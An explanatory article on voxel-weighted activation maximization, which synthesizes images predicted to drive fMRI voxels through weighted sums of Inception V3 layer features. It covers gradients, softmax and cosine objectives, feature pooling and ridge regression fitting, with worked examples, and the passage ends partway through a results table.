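# Whole-network activation maximization as a probe of visual selectivity in neural networks and the brain

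## Visual selectivity, fMRI and activation maximization

Activation maximization is a method for finding out what an artificial neural network responds to. A program starts from a blank or random image and alters it step by step to make a chosen response inside the network as large as possible. Machine-learning researchers first applied the method to single artificial neurons. The whole-network form instead maximizes a weighted sum of responses from layers across the network. If the weights come from brain scans, the finished image is a prediction of what a small patch of human visual cortex responds to most strongly. Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) introduced this version, abbreviated VWAM, in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*. In a doctoral dissertation, *Deep Neural Network-Based Simulations for Predicting, Controlling, and Characterizing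 BOLD fMRI Responses*, Shinkle (2025) pursues the wider aim of simulating and steering brain responses with neural networks.

Whole-network activation maximization is motivated by the gap between predicting a brain response and explaining it. Models built on neural networks can predict quite accurately how strongly a patch of visual cortex will respond to a picture, but, as Shinkle and Lescroart point out, they offer little insight into the specific features behind the response. Suppose a model correctly predicts that a patch will respond to every portrait in a test set. Eyes, skin, hair and rounded outlines occur together so often in portraits that a model relying on any one of them would score well, so accuracy alone cannot show which features matter. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, warns that even a model with near-perfect accuracy may be exploiting spurious correlations rather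 than capturing what neurons are tuned to. Conwell and Bonner describe a related difficulty in a talk abstract in the Vision Sciences Society's *Theory* (2025) session. Networks with different architectures, training tasks and training images all predict responses in the ventral visual cortex, the areas most concerned with recognizing things, about equally well.

The accurate prediction leaves out selectivity, the tendency of a neuron, a brain region or an artificial unit to respond more to some visual content than to other content. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) recounts a classic experiment from the 1950s, in which Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat various images while recording from a cell in its primary visual cortex. The cell fired strongly when a bar of light had a certain position and orientation. Neuroscientists say that the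 cell "prefers" such a bar, meaning only that the bar makes it fire more. The paper also mentions a unit (one artificial neuron) in the image-classifying network CaffeNet that responded to both human and lion faces. Someone who tested it only with photographs of people would have given it too narrow a label.

### What fMRI measures

Surgeons rarely have reason to place electrodes in a human brain, so most work on human visual cortex relies on functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects neural activity indirectly through changes in blood oxygen. When neurons in a region become more active, its blood supply increases and delivers more oxygen than the tissue uses, which alters the magnetic signal. This blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) response is slow, peaking around five seconds after a brief stimulus. In *Generic decoding of seen and imagined objects using hierarchical visual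 features*, Horikawa and Kamitani (2017) flashed each photograph for nine seconds and shifted their data by three seconds to allow for the lag.

The fMRI signal is also coarse. A scan divides the brain into small blocks called voxels and gives one number per voxel at each moment. Horikawa and Kamitani used voxels measuring 3 millimetres on each side, and Shinkle and Lescroart used voxels measuring 3.2 by 3.2 by 2.6 millimetres. Both have a volume of about 27 cubic millimetres and contain a very large number of neurons, whose activity the signal pools. A voxel that responds to both faces and bodies may contain cells that respond to both, or a mixture of cells that respond only to faces and cells that respond only to bodies. The size of the BOLD response alone does not distinguish these cases, and neither does an image made to maximize that response.

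An encoding model predicts brain responses from the stimulus. It describes each image by a list of numbers, called features, and predicts each voxel's response from them, usually as a weighted sum. The weights come from regression on scans of people looking at pictures or films. The features may be the outputs of simple edge filters or activations from a neural network. A decoding model instead uses brain activity to describe what the person saw.

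Researchers often treat a set of voxels as one region of interest (ROI), which they locate separately in each person. Horikawa and Kamitani mapped the early visual areas by showing a rotating wedge and an expanding ring of flickering checkerboard, which reveal the part of the visual field each patch of cortex covers. They located higher areas with a localizer, a short scan that compares responses to different kinds of pictures. The resulting regions contain hundreds of voxels. *Hierarchical Neural Representation of Dreamed Objects Revealed by Brain Decoding* (Horikawa and Kamitani, 2017), a companion study, reports 1,054 voxels in V1 and 614 in the fusiform face area for one participant.

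| Area | Full name | Responds most strongly to |
|---|---|---|
| V1, V2, V3 | First, second and third visual areas | Contrast and edges at a particular place in the visual field |
| LO | Lateral occipital area | Objects, more than scrambled pictures of them |
| OFA | Occipital face area | Faces |
| FFA | Fusiform face area | Faces |
| EBA | Extrastriate body area | Bodies and body parts |
| OPA | Occipital place area | Scenes |
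| PPA | Parahippocampal place area | Scenes and buildings |
| RSC | Retrosplenial complex | Scenes |
| hMT+ | Human middle temporal complex | Moving patterns, more than still ones |

These labels depend on which categories are compared. *An empirical investigation of the benefit of increasing the temporal resolution* defines FFA and OFA by a stronger response to faces than to houses, PPA by the reverse, and EBA by a stronger response to bodies than to houses. A different comparison can give a different map. In *Properties of face localizer activations and their application*, comparing faces with houses identified an FFA in both hemispheres, whereas comparing faces with mixed objects identified it only in the right. The size of the difference required is also a convention. *Individual differences in cortical face selectivity predict behavioral performance in face recognition* reports that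 a single neuron is usually considered selective if it responds at least twice as strongly to its preferred category as to any other. All such tests are limited to categories the experimenter thinks of beforehand.

An encoding model offers a way around this because it can predict responses to images that nobody has been shown in a scanner. *Pixels to Voxels* (2014) used a model based on a neural network to rank 170,000 natural images by a voxel's predicted response. The top and bottom of the ranking gave a rough idea of the voxel's selectivity. For a voxel in PPA, the model predicted more activity for images containing scenes and less for images containing texture. The ranking is still hard to interpret, for reasons that Nguyen and colleagues described for artificial units. If a photograph of a bird on a branch ranks highest, the response may depend on the bird or on the branch. The most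 informative image may also be missing from the collection. Activation maximization constructs the image instead, which avoids the second problem and eases the first.

### Layers, gradients and one worked step

An image-recognition network calculates an output, such as a score for each of a thousand object categories, from an image's pixel values. It does this in layers, typically 10 to 30 in the networks described in *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015). In a typical layer, each unit multiplies numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds the products and applies a simple rule to the sum, such as turning negative values into zero. The result is the unit's activation. Training on a large set of photographs sets the weights. *Inceptionism* gives a rough picture of the trained network, in which units in the first layers respond to edges and corners, those in the middle to shapes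 and components such as a door or a leaf, and those near the end to whole buildings or trees.

Because the network is a chain of simple calculations, we can compute how much a unit's activation would change if any one pixel became slightly brighter. The list of these sensitivities, one per pixel, is the gradient of the activation with respect to the image. The backpropagation algorithm computes the whole list in a single pass from the unit back to the pixels. Training uses the same algorithm to adjust the weights, whereas activation maximization keeps the weights fixed and changes the image.

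Write x for the image and a(x) for the activation of the chosen unit. The aim is the image

x* = argmax a(x),

meaning the x at which a(x) is largest. Since no formula gives this image directly for a deep network, the program approaches it by repeated small steps along the gradient:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε · ∂a(xₜ)/∂xₜ

Here xₜ is the image after t steps and ε is a step size, which the researcher picks by trial.

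Suppose an image has just two pixels, x₁ and x₂, each ranging from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A first-layer unit computes h = 2x₁ − x₂, and a second-layer unit squares the result, so a = h². If the starting image is uniform grey, (0.5, 0.5), then h = 0.5 and a = 0.25. The gradient is calculated backwards from a. A small change in h changes a by 2h = 1 times as much. A small change in x₁ changes h by 2 times as much, and one in x₂ by −1 times as much. Multiplying along each path gives the gradient (2, −1), so brightening the first pixel raises the activation and brightening the second lowers it. A step along the gradient with ε = 0.1 gives the new image (0.5 + 0.2, 0.5 − 0.1) = (0.7, 0.4). Now h = 1 and a = 1, four times the starting activation.

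The gradient changes to (4, −2) at the new image, so the program has to recompute it before each step. The next step would take the first pixel to 1.1, brighter than white. Without a limit on pixel values, this activation has no maximum. Within the limit, the best image is (1, 0), a white pixel beside a black one, where a = 4. This image shows that the unit is a crude edge detector. Gradient steps find a local maximum, but it may not be the highest one. From (0.2, 0.6), for example, the gradient is (−0.8, 0.4), and the steps lead to (0, 1), where a is only 1 and no small permitted change increases it.

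### From digits to DeepDream

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues gave activation maximization its name in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009). They trained small networks on handwritten digits, 28 pixels square, and on patches of natural images, 12 pixels square. They kept the norm (overall magnitude) of the optimized image fixed by rescaling it after every step to the average norm of the training examples. To see how much the starting point mattered, they ran the optimization from nine random images per unit. Most runs arrived at roughly the same pattern, even for units in the third layer. This surprised them, because the activation of such a unit is a complicated function of the pixels and could have many separate peaks. They also fed each finished pattern to the other units, and it mainly activated the unit it had been optimized for. These results suggest that one image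 characterized a unit rather well, though they came from small networks and very small images.

The technique reached a wide public in 2015, when Mordvintsev and colleagues, then at Google, applied it to larger networks. They started with random noise and altered it towards whatever a classifier scored as a banana, which worked only once they constrained the image to share some statistics of natural pictures. Their images for "dumbbell" included a muscular arm, and they suggested that the network had perhaps never seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it. A classifier of this kind could label ordinary photographs of dumbbells correctly while relying partly on the arm, and its accuracy would not reveal this. In a variant that became known as DeepDream, they started from a photograph and amplified whatever a whole layer already responded to, so a cloud that looked slightly like a bird became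 more birdlike with each pass. Lower layers produced strokes and ornamental patterns, and higher layers produced whole objects.

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) made the technique more systematic and argued that optimization separates what drives a unit from what merely accompanies the cause in photographs. Their examples show that a single image can still mislead. One unit in the network GoogLeNet yielded an image with eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested that it responded to the top of a dog's head. When they optimized several images at once and rewarded differences among them, some had no eyes and one had edges that curved upward, but all had the texture of fur. Photographs that activated the unit broadly fit this pattern, including one of a spoon with a similar colour and texture. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars.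 These results weaken Erhan and colleagues' hope that one dominant pattern would normally be enough.

By then, researchers had begun to show preferred images beside brain data. Horikawa and Kamitani scanned five people looking at photographs of objects and trained decoders to predict, from the scans, the activations of about 1,000 units in each of a network's eight layers. They used activation maximization to show what a sample of these units respond to. Across the layers, the images progressed from edge-like patterns through textures and object parts to intact objects. Beside two of the images, they mapped the voxels that helped to predict the unit's activation. These voxels lay mainly around V1 to V3 for a unit in the second layer, and further forward in the brain for one in the eighth. Their dream study also used preferred images to illustrate the network's layers.

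The images in both studies show what the network's units respond to. A decoder can establish that a voxel helps predict a unit that responds to fur, for example, but the same voxel may help predict hundreds of other units, so the image of fur doesn't show what the voxel itself responds to. Finding that out requires maximizing the voxel's own response. Nguyen and colleagues note that a(x) in the formula can stand for any neural response of interest, including that of a group of units. It can therefore be the response that an encoding model predicts for a voxel, provided that the gradient of that response can be computed with respect to the pixels.

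## From one unit to a weighted sum over all layers

VWAM's target is a weighted sum over many layers, and it is easiest to understand if we start from a single unit and build up step by step.

### Units, channels, classes and layers

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes the activations in one layer of an image-recognition network as a three-dimensional block. Two dimensions give the position in the image, and the third gives the detector, or channel. The network applies every detector at every position, so each channel contains many units that respond to the same pattern in different places. In *Cracking the neural code for word recognition in convolutional neural networks* (2024), Agrawal and Dehaene trained a small network, CORnet-Z, to read words. One of its layers has 14 by 14 positions and 256 channels, or 50,176 units.

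| Target | What the program maximizes |
|---|---|
| Unit | The activation of one channel at one position |
| Channel | The activations of one channel, added over all positions |
| Class output | The network's score for one category, such as "banana" |
| Whole layer | The squares of all the activations in a layer, added together |
| Direction in a layer | A weighted sum of the layer's activations |
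| Weighted sum over all layers | A weighted sum of activations from every sampled layer |

Most of the images in *Feature Visualization* were made by maximizing the activation of a channel. DeepDream maximizes the sum of squared activations over a whole layer. The derivative of a squared activation h² is 2h, so each unit affects the image in proportion to its current activation, and DeepDream amplifies whatever the layer already responds to.

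### Directions in a layer

Suppose a layer has three units with activations 2, 0 and 5. We can treat these numbers as the coordinates of a point, h = (2, 0, 5), in a space with one axis per unit. A list of weights v, also one per unit, then defines a direction in that space, and the target is the dot product

v · h = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + v₃h₃.

A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0. For a channel in the CORnet-Z layer, the weights for its 196 positions are 1 and the others are 0. A class score is also a weighted sum of the activations just before the output, plus a constant.

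*Feature Visualization* gives a simple example of a direction that combines two units. One unit in GoogLeNet responded to black-and-white images and another to mosaics. Maximizing the sum of their activations produced a black-and-white mosaic. Networks normally use units in combination, and *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) compares studying isolated units to learning the 26 letters without seeing how they form words.

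It is less clear which directions are worth visualizing. Szegedy and colleagues found random directions as meaningful as single units, but Bau, Zhou and colleagues later found that single units were interpretable more often. In the images in *Feature Visualization*, random directions often looked interpretable, but less often than single units did. The article gives no general rule for choosing a direction. With brain data, researchers can use regression to choose one, by finding the weighted sum of units that best predicts a given voxel's response.

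### One output unit that reads from every layer

The next step is to let the weights cover more than one layer. Write f₁(x) for the features taken from the first sampled layer when the network processes image x, f₂(x) for those from the second, and so on up to fₙ(x). Joining these lists end to end gives one long vector f(x). The weight vector w divides at the same points into w₁, w₂ and so on, and the target becomes

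s(x) = w · f(x) = w₁·f₁(x) + w₂·f₂(x) + … + wₙ·fₙ(x).

A direction in layer 2 is the case where every weight outside w₂ is zero. Weights can also be negative, which makes the optimization avoid the feature. Xplique, a software library for explaining neural networks, allows similar mixtures. An example on its documentation page, also titled *Feature Visualization*, adds a class score to three times the overall activation of one layer and subtracts five times the activation of a channel in another.

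Shinkle and Lescroart sampled 21 layers of Inception V3, an image classifier, from its first convolution to its class scores. After shrinking the larger layers, they had about 78,000 features per image. They describe the regression weights as a new fully connected layer appended to the network, with one output unit for each voxel. This is arithmetically accurate, since the network's own units also start from weighted sums. Unlike those units, each new unit takes input from all the sampled layers and leaves negative totals unchanged.

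Software that can maximize the "banana" unit can also maximize the voxel's unit, without any change to the original network. But training on photographs shaped the "banana" unit together with the layers beneath it, while the voxel's unit can only use features that the network learned for classifying objects. If a voxel responds to something those features don't capture, no choice of w will make it appear in the image.

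### How each layer contributes to the gradient

Since s(x) is a sum, its gradient is a sum too:

∂s/∂x = J₁ᵀw₁ + J₂ᵀw₂ + … + Jₙᵀwₙ.

Here Jₖ is a table of sensitivities with a row for each feature in layer k and a column for each pixel. Multiplying its transpose by wₖ gives one number per pixel, and these numbers form the gradient we would get if layer k were the only layer in the target. Each step therefore changes the image using the sum of these gradients over all n layers.

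The program doesn't need n separate passes to calculate them, because each layer is a function of the one before. Let Dₖ hold the sensitivities of layer k to layer k−1, with the image as layer 0. Backpropagation starts at the last sampled layer with gₙ = wₙ and works towards the pixels:

gₖ₋₁ = wₖ₋₁ + Dₖᵀgₖ, and finally ∂s/∂x = D₁ᵀg₁.

At each layer, the program adds that layer's own weights to the gradient coming back from the layers above, then passes the sum down. This takes only one backward pass, as it does for a single unit.

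The two-pixel network from the previous section, with h = 2x₁ − x₂ and a = h², shows how the gradients from two layers can point in opposite directions. Maximizing a alone from the starting image (0.2, 0.6) reached a value of only 1. If we instead maximize both layers with a weight of 1 each, the objective is s = h + a. The first layer contributes (2, −1) to the gradient. The second contributes 2h times that, which is (−0.8, 0.4) at the starting image, where h is −0.2. The first contribution is larger, so the total is (1.2, −0.6). A step of 0.1 along this gradient gives the image (0.32, 0.54), where h is 0.1 and both contributions point in the same direction. The optimization continues to (1, 0), where s is 6. Adding h to the objective specifies which side of the edge should be bright, which a alone does not because squaring removes the sign.

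In a real network, the layers' contributions differ mainly in scale and content. A unit's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect it, and the unit's gradient is zero for every pixel outside that area. Units in early layers have small receptive fields, so they add edges, colours and fine texture at specific places. Units in later layers have larger receptive fields and add parts of objects or whole objects. They can also combine things that earlier layers represent separately. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, which compares InceptionV1's layers, sand and water are distinct in a middle layer but have merged into one sandbar-like pattern by the last. If the layers' contributions are similar in size, a voxel with weights in all of them should therefore yield an image with both local detail and larger objects.

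A layer whose features are very sensitive to the pixels can dominate the total even if its weights are modest. Gradients from later layers also pass back through more of the steps that reduce the image's resolution. According to *Feature Visualization*, each such step adds a checkerboard pattern to the gradient, which appears to be an important source of the noise in images optimized without constraints.

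### Why one layer may not be enough

A voxel might respond most to a furry animal in the lower left of the visual field. Early layers preserve position but have no features for animals. Those features appear in late layers, where information about position may be lost. Inception V3 discards any remaining position information near its end, where it averages each channel over all positions. A model that used only the class scores could predict the voxel's response to animals in general but could not represent its preference for the lower left.

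Agrawal and Dehaene measured a loss of this kind in their word-reading network, whose main layers are named after the visual areas V1, V2, V4 and IT (inferior temporal cortex). They embedded a unit's preferred letter among letters it responded to least, as in "xoxx", and varied the letter's position in the string and the string's position in the image. All the word-selective units in the V1 layer responded to the letter only at a fixed place in the image. This fell to 20.8% in the IT layer and 3.4% in the layer after it, which averages over positions. In this last layer, 83.1% of the word-selective units responded to the letter's place in the word, such as first or last, wherever the word appeared. A target defined on this layer would suit a voxel that responds to the first letter of a word, but not one that responds to letters near the left edge of the image.

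*Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them* (2025) reaches a similar view from practical work in computer vision. It shows images optimized for randomly chosen units in several large models, with an untrained model as a control. The images differ between layers and between models, and the most useful layer depends on the task. The paper uses these findings to justify building classifiers that can draw on all layers at once. Its tasks are engineering ones, so it supports brain models only indirectly.

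Shinkle and Lescroart argue that models restricted to one layer may miss complex selectivity across the human visual system. They contrast their approach with that of Bashivan and colleagues, who used a single layer to make images for neurons in monkey area V4. One well-chosen middle layer may be adequate for a single area in the middle of the visual hierarchy. Using many layers is easier to justify when one model has to cover everything from V2 to the fusiform face area, or when nobody knows in advance which layer fits a voxel. Shinkle and Lescroart report good predictions from the combined model but don't compare it with single-layer versions, so how much the extra layers add is still unknown.

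### When raising one unit also raises others

Maximizing a target does not limit what else in the network becomes active. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, an image optimized for the output "hartebeest" is likely to activate "impala" strongly as well, because the two antelopes look alike, and the impala score may even be higher. Such an image shows horns, brown hair and slender legs, but not the features particular to a hartebeest.

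The survey's remedy is to maximize the unit's share of the activation in its layer. The softmax function calculates this share as

pᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ),

where aᵢ is the activation of the target unit and the sum runs over all units in the layer. Suppose that only two outputs matter and that hartebeest scores 5 and impala 4. The hartebeest share is then 0.73. Horns that raise both scores by 3 leave the share at 0.73, so the optimization gains nothing by adding them. The gradient of the logarithm of the share makes the same point:

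∂log pᵢ/∂x = ∂aᵢ/∂x − Σⱼ pⱼ ∂aⱼ/∂x.

The second term subtracts an average of all the units' gradients, weighted toward the most active units. With only two units, the right-hand side reduces to 0.27 times the difference between the hartebeest gradient and the impala gradient, so whatever the two animals share cancels out.

Nguyen and colleagues consider selective images easier to interpret, and note that neuroscientists prefer them. *Feature Visualization* is more doubtful. In the example above, lowering the impala score from 4 to 1 raises the hartebeest share to 0.98 without making the image any more like a hartebeest. *Feature Visualization* reports that raw class scores gave better-looking images than probabilities did. It suggests that softmax may be harder to optimize through, whereas the usual explanation is that the optimization suppresses the alternatives. The formula gives the softmax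 explanation some support, since the gradient of log pᵢ shrinks towards zero as the share approaches 1. The article adds that probabilities can work well as targets if a trained image generator keeps the pictures realistic.

For voxels, Shinkle and Lescroart handle the same problem by subtracting the average weights of the comparison voxels or regions from the target's weights. This also removes what the targets have in common. The main difference from softmax is that the amount subtracted is fixed before optimization begins, whereas softmax puts more weight on whichever competing unit is currently most active.

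### Strength and direction

A weighted sum has another side effect, which comes from the geometry of the dot product. It can be written as

w · f = |w| |f| cos θ,

where |w| and |f| are the lengths of the two vectors and θ is the angle between them. An image can therefore raise the target in two ways. It can bring the features closer to the proportions that w specifies, which reduces θ, or it can make the features stronger overall, which increases |f|.

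For example, the direction v = (0.6, 0.8) in a two-unit layer has length 1. An image with activations (3, 4) matches the proportions of v exactly, and its dot product with v is 5. An image with activations (10, 0) activates only the first unit, but its dot product is 6. An optimizer using the plain dot product would favour the second image, even though v gives more weight to the unit that stays at zero.

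Cosine similarity, which is cos θ on its own, ignores strength. It gives the two images 1 and 0.6 respectively. But it would also give a perfect score to an image so faint that the activations were only (0.03, 0.04). *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* uses a compromise, multiplying the dot product by a power of the cosine:

(h · v) × (cos θ)ᵖ.

With p = 1 the scores become 5 and 3.6, so the image with the right proportions ranks first. A higher p gives the angle more weight, and Xplique sets it to 2 by default. The atlas article found this target helpful, along with a rescaling of the activation space that evens out its stretched directions, but says the reasons are not fully understood.

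Shinkle and Lescroart use the plain dot product. They scale the final weights to length 1, which keeps the rate of optimization consistent across voxels but does not limit |f|. There is a good reason to leave |f| in the objective. The encoding model predicts a response from the dot product, which depends on the strength of the features, and real neurons in early visual areas do respond more to higher contrast. Multiplying by a cosine would give a number that no longer predicts the BOLD response. The risk is that the optimization will drive the features far beyond their values in the films used for fitting, where the weighted sum has not been tested.

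### Preferred images in models without brain data

Researchers also use these targets to study networks themselves. Agrawal and Dehaene studied how a network recognizes a word regardless of its size, font and position. They trained CORnet-Z on 1,000 categories of photographs, then added 1,000 written words. The French version identified 88.2% of test words correctly. To see what the units in each layer responded to, they showed it three French words, AIR, PAIN and SQUARE, and picked the most active unit in every layer. They then ran activation maximization for up to 1,000 steps, always using the unit at the centre of the chosen channel so that the pattern would appear in the middle of the image.

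Units in the V1 and V2 layers yielded dark lines and curves on white, presumably because the training words appeared on a plain background. In the IT and output layers, the images contained recognizable pieces of words that partly matched the word used to choose the unit. These pieces repeated across the image, with gaps at least one letter wide. The repetition reflects a property of the network, since several copies of a fragment more strongly activate a unit that responds to it anywhere within a large receptive field. Repetition can also make a late-layer image look quite unlike any normal stimulus.

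The optimized images suggested what the units responded to, but the researchers needed controlled stimuli to establish how. The evidence that units code a letter's order in the word came from the strings described earlier and a version with spaces between the letters. In the spaced version, units in the V2 and V4 layers kept responding to a letter in the middle of the string if it had a blank on the correct side. They were detecting a letter next to a space, and units in the IT layer combined such signals into a code for position in the word.

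Newer work has moved from single units towards directions, but *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still defines its target as one neuron or channel. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses the simplest combination of units. It identifies the units in a layer that contributed to a particular classification and maximizes the sum of their activations, which is equivalent to using a direction whose weights are all 1 or 0.

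Other researchers find the directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that encodes a layer's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which may be active for any image, and then reconstructs the activations from them. This limit encourages each feature to represent one thing, whereas a single unit may respond to several. It seems to work at least partly, since human raters in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found such features easier to interpret than single units in every layer of three vision models. *SALVE* (2025) applies activation maximization to these features, starting from random noise and penalizing extreme pixel values and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

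Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, extended the idea across three models: DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer trained to classify photographs. At each training step, they encoded the final-layer activations of one randomly chosen model into a shared list of features, then used that list to reconstruct the activations of all three. After training, each feature should mean the same thing in every model. The researchers could then optimize a separate image for each model for the same feature, a procedure they call coordinated activation maximization. Their examples include curves, the haunches of animals and faces in crowds. Differences between the images for one feature indicate how the models represent the same content differently. Unlike VWAM, which combines layers, this method combines models and uses only the final layer of each.

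The target can also be the output of a larger brain model instead of a weighted sum. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, used an existing model that predicts fMRI responses from the activations of V-JEPA 2, a 40-layer vision network. With both models held fixed, they optimized still images to maximize the predicted responses of seven regions. From V1 to V4, the patterns became larger and more complex. The fusiform face area gave face-like features, the parahippocampal place area gave straight-line patterns, and the middle temporal area, which responds to motion, gave radial streaks even though the images were still. The images for the face area drove its predicted response about four times as high as a natural photograph of a face did. Bladon and Bent take this as a sign that the method produces adversarial "super-stimuli"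 rather than typical examples of what the region responds to. The fourfold increase is only a prediction, and it would take a scan to test whether the region itself responds that way.

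## Fitting the weights to fMRI responses

VWAM's weighted sum needs a weight for every feature, and these weights are fitted to fMRI scans of people watching films. Shinkle and Lescroart thought it infeasible to train a whole network to predict fMRI responses, because no realistic amount of scanning could determine so many connections, so they left Inception V3 unchanged and fitted only the feature weights.

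The films come from a dataset that Huth and colleagues published in 2012. It has 120 minutes of short clips for fitting and 9 minutes for testing, showing people, animals, objects and landscapes. Participants looked at a cross in the centre of the screen, so each part of the picture always fell on the same part of their visual field. Shinkle's dissertation uses the same films and nearly the same model.

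| | Shinkle and Lescroart | Shinkle |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 6 | 5 |
| Regression software | tikreg | Himalaya |
| Cross-validation | 10 splits, 10 resamplings | 5 folds |

The paper reuses earlier scans of five people and adds one new participant. The dissertation's five participants include three women, but the paper's six include only two, so either the groups overlap only partly or one description contains an error.

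### From a film frame to 78,000 features

The program resizes and crops each frame to 299 by 299 pixels, standardizes its colours and runs it through Inception V3. The 21 sampled layers give millions of activations per frame, so the program has to shrink the outputs of the larger layers.

Shinkle and Lescroart do this with a rule that allows each layer at most 5,000 features. For a layer with C channels and n spatial dimensions, the number of positions to keep along each dimension is

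S = ⌊(5000 / C)^(1/n)⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. A still image has two spatial dimensions, so the exponent is a square root. For a layer with 32 channels, 5000/32 is 156.25 and its square root is 12.5, so S is 12. The program lays a 12 by 12 grid over each channel and keeps one number per cell. In the dissertation this number is the largest activation in the cell, a choice known as max pooling.

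| Channels | Square root of 5000/C | Grid | Features kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 12.50 | 12 × 12 | 4,608 |
| 288 | 4.17 | 4 × 4 | 4,608 |
| 768 | 2.55 | 2 × 2 | 3,072 |
| 2,048 | 1.56 | 1 × 1 | 2,048 |

Joined end to end, the 21 shortened lists form the vector of about 78,000 features. (With the standard network's channel counts, the rule gives closer to 70,000. The paper doesn't explain the difference.)

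Any layer with more than 1,250 channels is reduced to a single cell and loses all information about position. This includes Inception V3's last blocks, which respond to the most complex patterns. Inside the network, each of their channels still has an 8 by 8 grid of positions, but the rule reduces that grid to one number. With max pooling, the number is the channel's strongest activation anywhere in the picture.

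The films covered 20 by 20 degrees of the visual field, so each cell is about 1.7 degrees wide in the 12 by 12 grid and 10 degrees wide in the 2 by 2 grid. If a voxel prefers furry animals in the lower left, the 768-channel layers can therefore represent that preference to within a quadrant. Earlier layers can represent location more precisely, but only for simpler patterns.

### Matching a fast film to a slow signal

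The films ran at 15 frames per second, but the scanner recorded brain activity only once every 2 seconds. The program averages the features of the 30 frames in each 2-second window, which reduces 120 minutes of film to 3,600 samples. Averaging discards the order of the frames within each window.

The BOLD response also lags behind the picture, so the model predicts it from the features of the windows 2, 4 and 6 seconds earlier. Write u₂, u₄ and u₆ for the three lists of weights, each with about 78,000 entries. The predicted response at time t is

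ŷ(t) = u₂·f(t−2) + u₄·f(t−4) + u₆·f(t−6).

With a separate weight for every feature and delay, researchers don't have to assume one response curve for the whole brain, as explained in *Voxelwise modeling framework* by the Gallant Lab, which recorded the films' original scans. A voxel that responds quickly can have larger weights at 2 seconds, and a slower one can have larger weights at 6 seconds.

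Image synthesis needs one weight vector, however, because a still image has only one set of features. Shinkle and Lescroart do not state, in the paper or its supplement, how they combine the three sets of weights, so anyone reproducing the method from the text alone has to choose. Gallant Lab's *Setup Google Colab*, a tutorial based on the same film data, averages the weights over the lags when interpreting them. Averaging is a natural choice for VWAM too. If an image stays on the screen, its features are the same at all three lags, and the prediction becomes (u₂ + u₄ + u₆)·f. The average points in the same direction as this sum, and VWAM later scales its weights to length 1, so the average and the sum would give the same image. Keeping only the strongest lag, or normalizing each set before combining them, could give a different image.

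### Ridge regression

Three lags of 78,000 features make about 234,000 weights per voxel, but there are only 3,600 samples to fit them, so ordinary least squares has no unique solution. Many sets of weights would fit the training data perfectly, including its noise, and most would predict responses to new films badly.

Ridge regression settles the matter with a penalty on large weights. It finds the weights β that minimize

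|y − Xβ|² + α|β|²,

and the solution is

β̂ = (XᵀX + αI)⁻¹ Xᵀy.

X is a table with one row per 2-second window and one column per lagged feature. The vector y holds the voxel's responses, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and I is the identity matrix. The number α sets the strength of the penalty. There is no penalty at α = 0, and the weights shrink towards zero as α grows.

Both the paper and the dissertation try 15 values of α between 1 and 10 billion, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and choose one for each voxel by cross-validation. The program fits the model to part of the training film, measures how well it predicts the rest, repeats this with other divisions and keeps the α that predicts best. Neighbouring fMRI samples resemble each other, so if a split separates adjacent windows, a model that has fitted noise can still appear to predict well, and the chosen α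 may be too small. Gallant Lab keeps each scanning run whole for this reason. Neither the paper nor the dissertation reports whether its splits followed the runs.

The same solution has another form, which Gallant Lab recommends when features outnumber samples because it is quicker to compute:

β̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + αI)⁻¹ y.

The matrix to invert now has 3,600 rows instead of 234,000. Xᵀ multiplies a list of 3,600 numbers, one per window, so β̂ is a weighted sum of the feature vectors from the training film. The preferences VWAM later displays are therefore limited by what those two hours of clips contained. A feature that was zero throughout the film gets a weight of exactly zero, however strongly it might drive the voxel.

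### What unscaled features do

Ridge regression depends on the units in which we measure the features. With a single feature x, the formula reduces to

β̂ = Σxy / (Σx² + α),

which is the ordinary least-squares weight multiplied by Σx² / (Σx² + α). Suppose Σx² is 100 and α is 100. The multiplier is then 0.5, so the feature contributes half as much to the prediction as it would without the penalty. If we multiply every value of x by 10, Σx² becomes 10,000 and the multiplier rises to 0.99. The feature carries the same information as before, but the penalty now barely affects it, because a feature with larger values needs only a small weight.

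Shinkle left the network's features on their original scales, so layers with large and variable activations had this advantage. The Gallant Lab prefers not to divide features by their standard deviations, because relative scale is meaningful when all the features come from the stimulus in a consistent way, and because dividing would inflate features that rarely occur. This argument is stronger within a layer than between layers, because the typical size of a layer's activations depends partly on how the network's designers normalized it, which has nothing to do with the brain.

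A feature that appears twice gets a similar advantage. VWAM samples both Inception V3's final averaging layer and the dropout layer after it. Dropout switches off random units during training but normally changes nothing afterwards, so the two layers should supply the same 2,048 features. Ridge regression can then split a weight w equally between the two copies of a feature, which reduces the penalty from w² to 2(w/2)² = w²/2.

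Banded ridge regression, which the Gallant Lab uses for models with several kinds of features, gives each group of features its own penalty α and tends to put little weight on groups that are redundant or unhelpful. If each layer were a group, the data could determine how strongly to penalize each layer's weights. VWAM uses one α per voxel for all layers, so the balance between fine texture and whole objects in its images may partly reflect the scale of the layers' activations.

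### Why fewer features can predict better

Shrinking the layers discards information, which might reduce accuracy. Shinkle tested this by fitting models to 80% of the training film and predicting responses to the rest.

| Limit on features per layer | Accuracy, max pooling | Accuracy, average pooling | Reduction in features |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3167 | 0.3167 | 1× |
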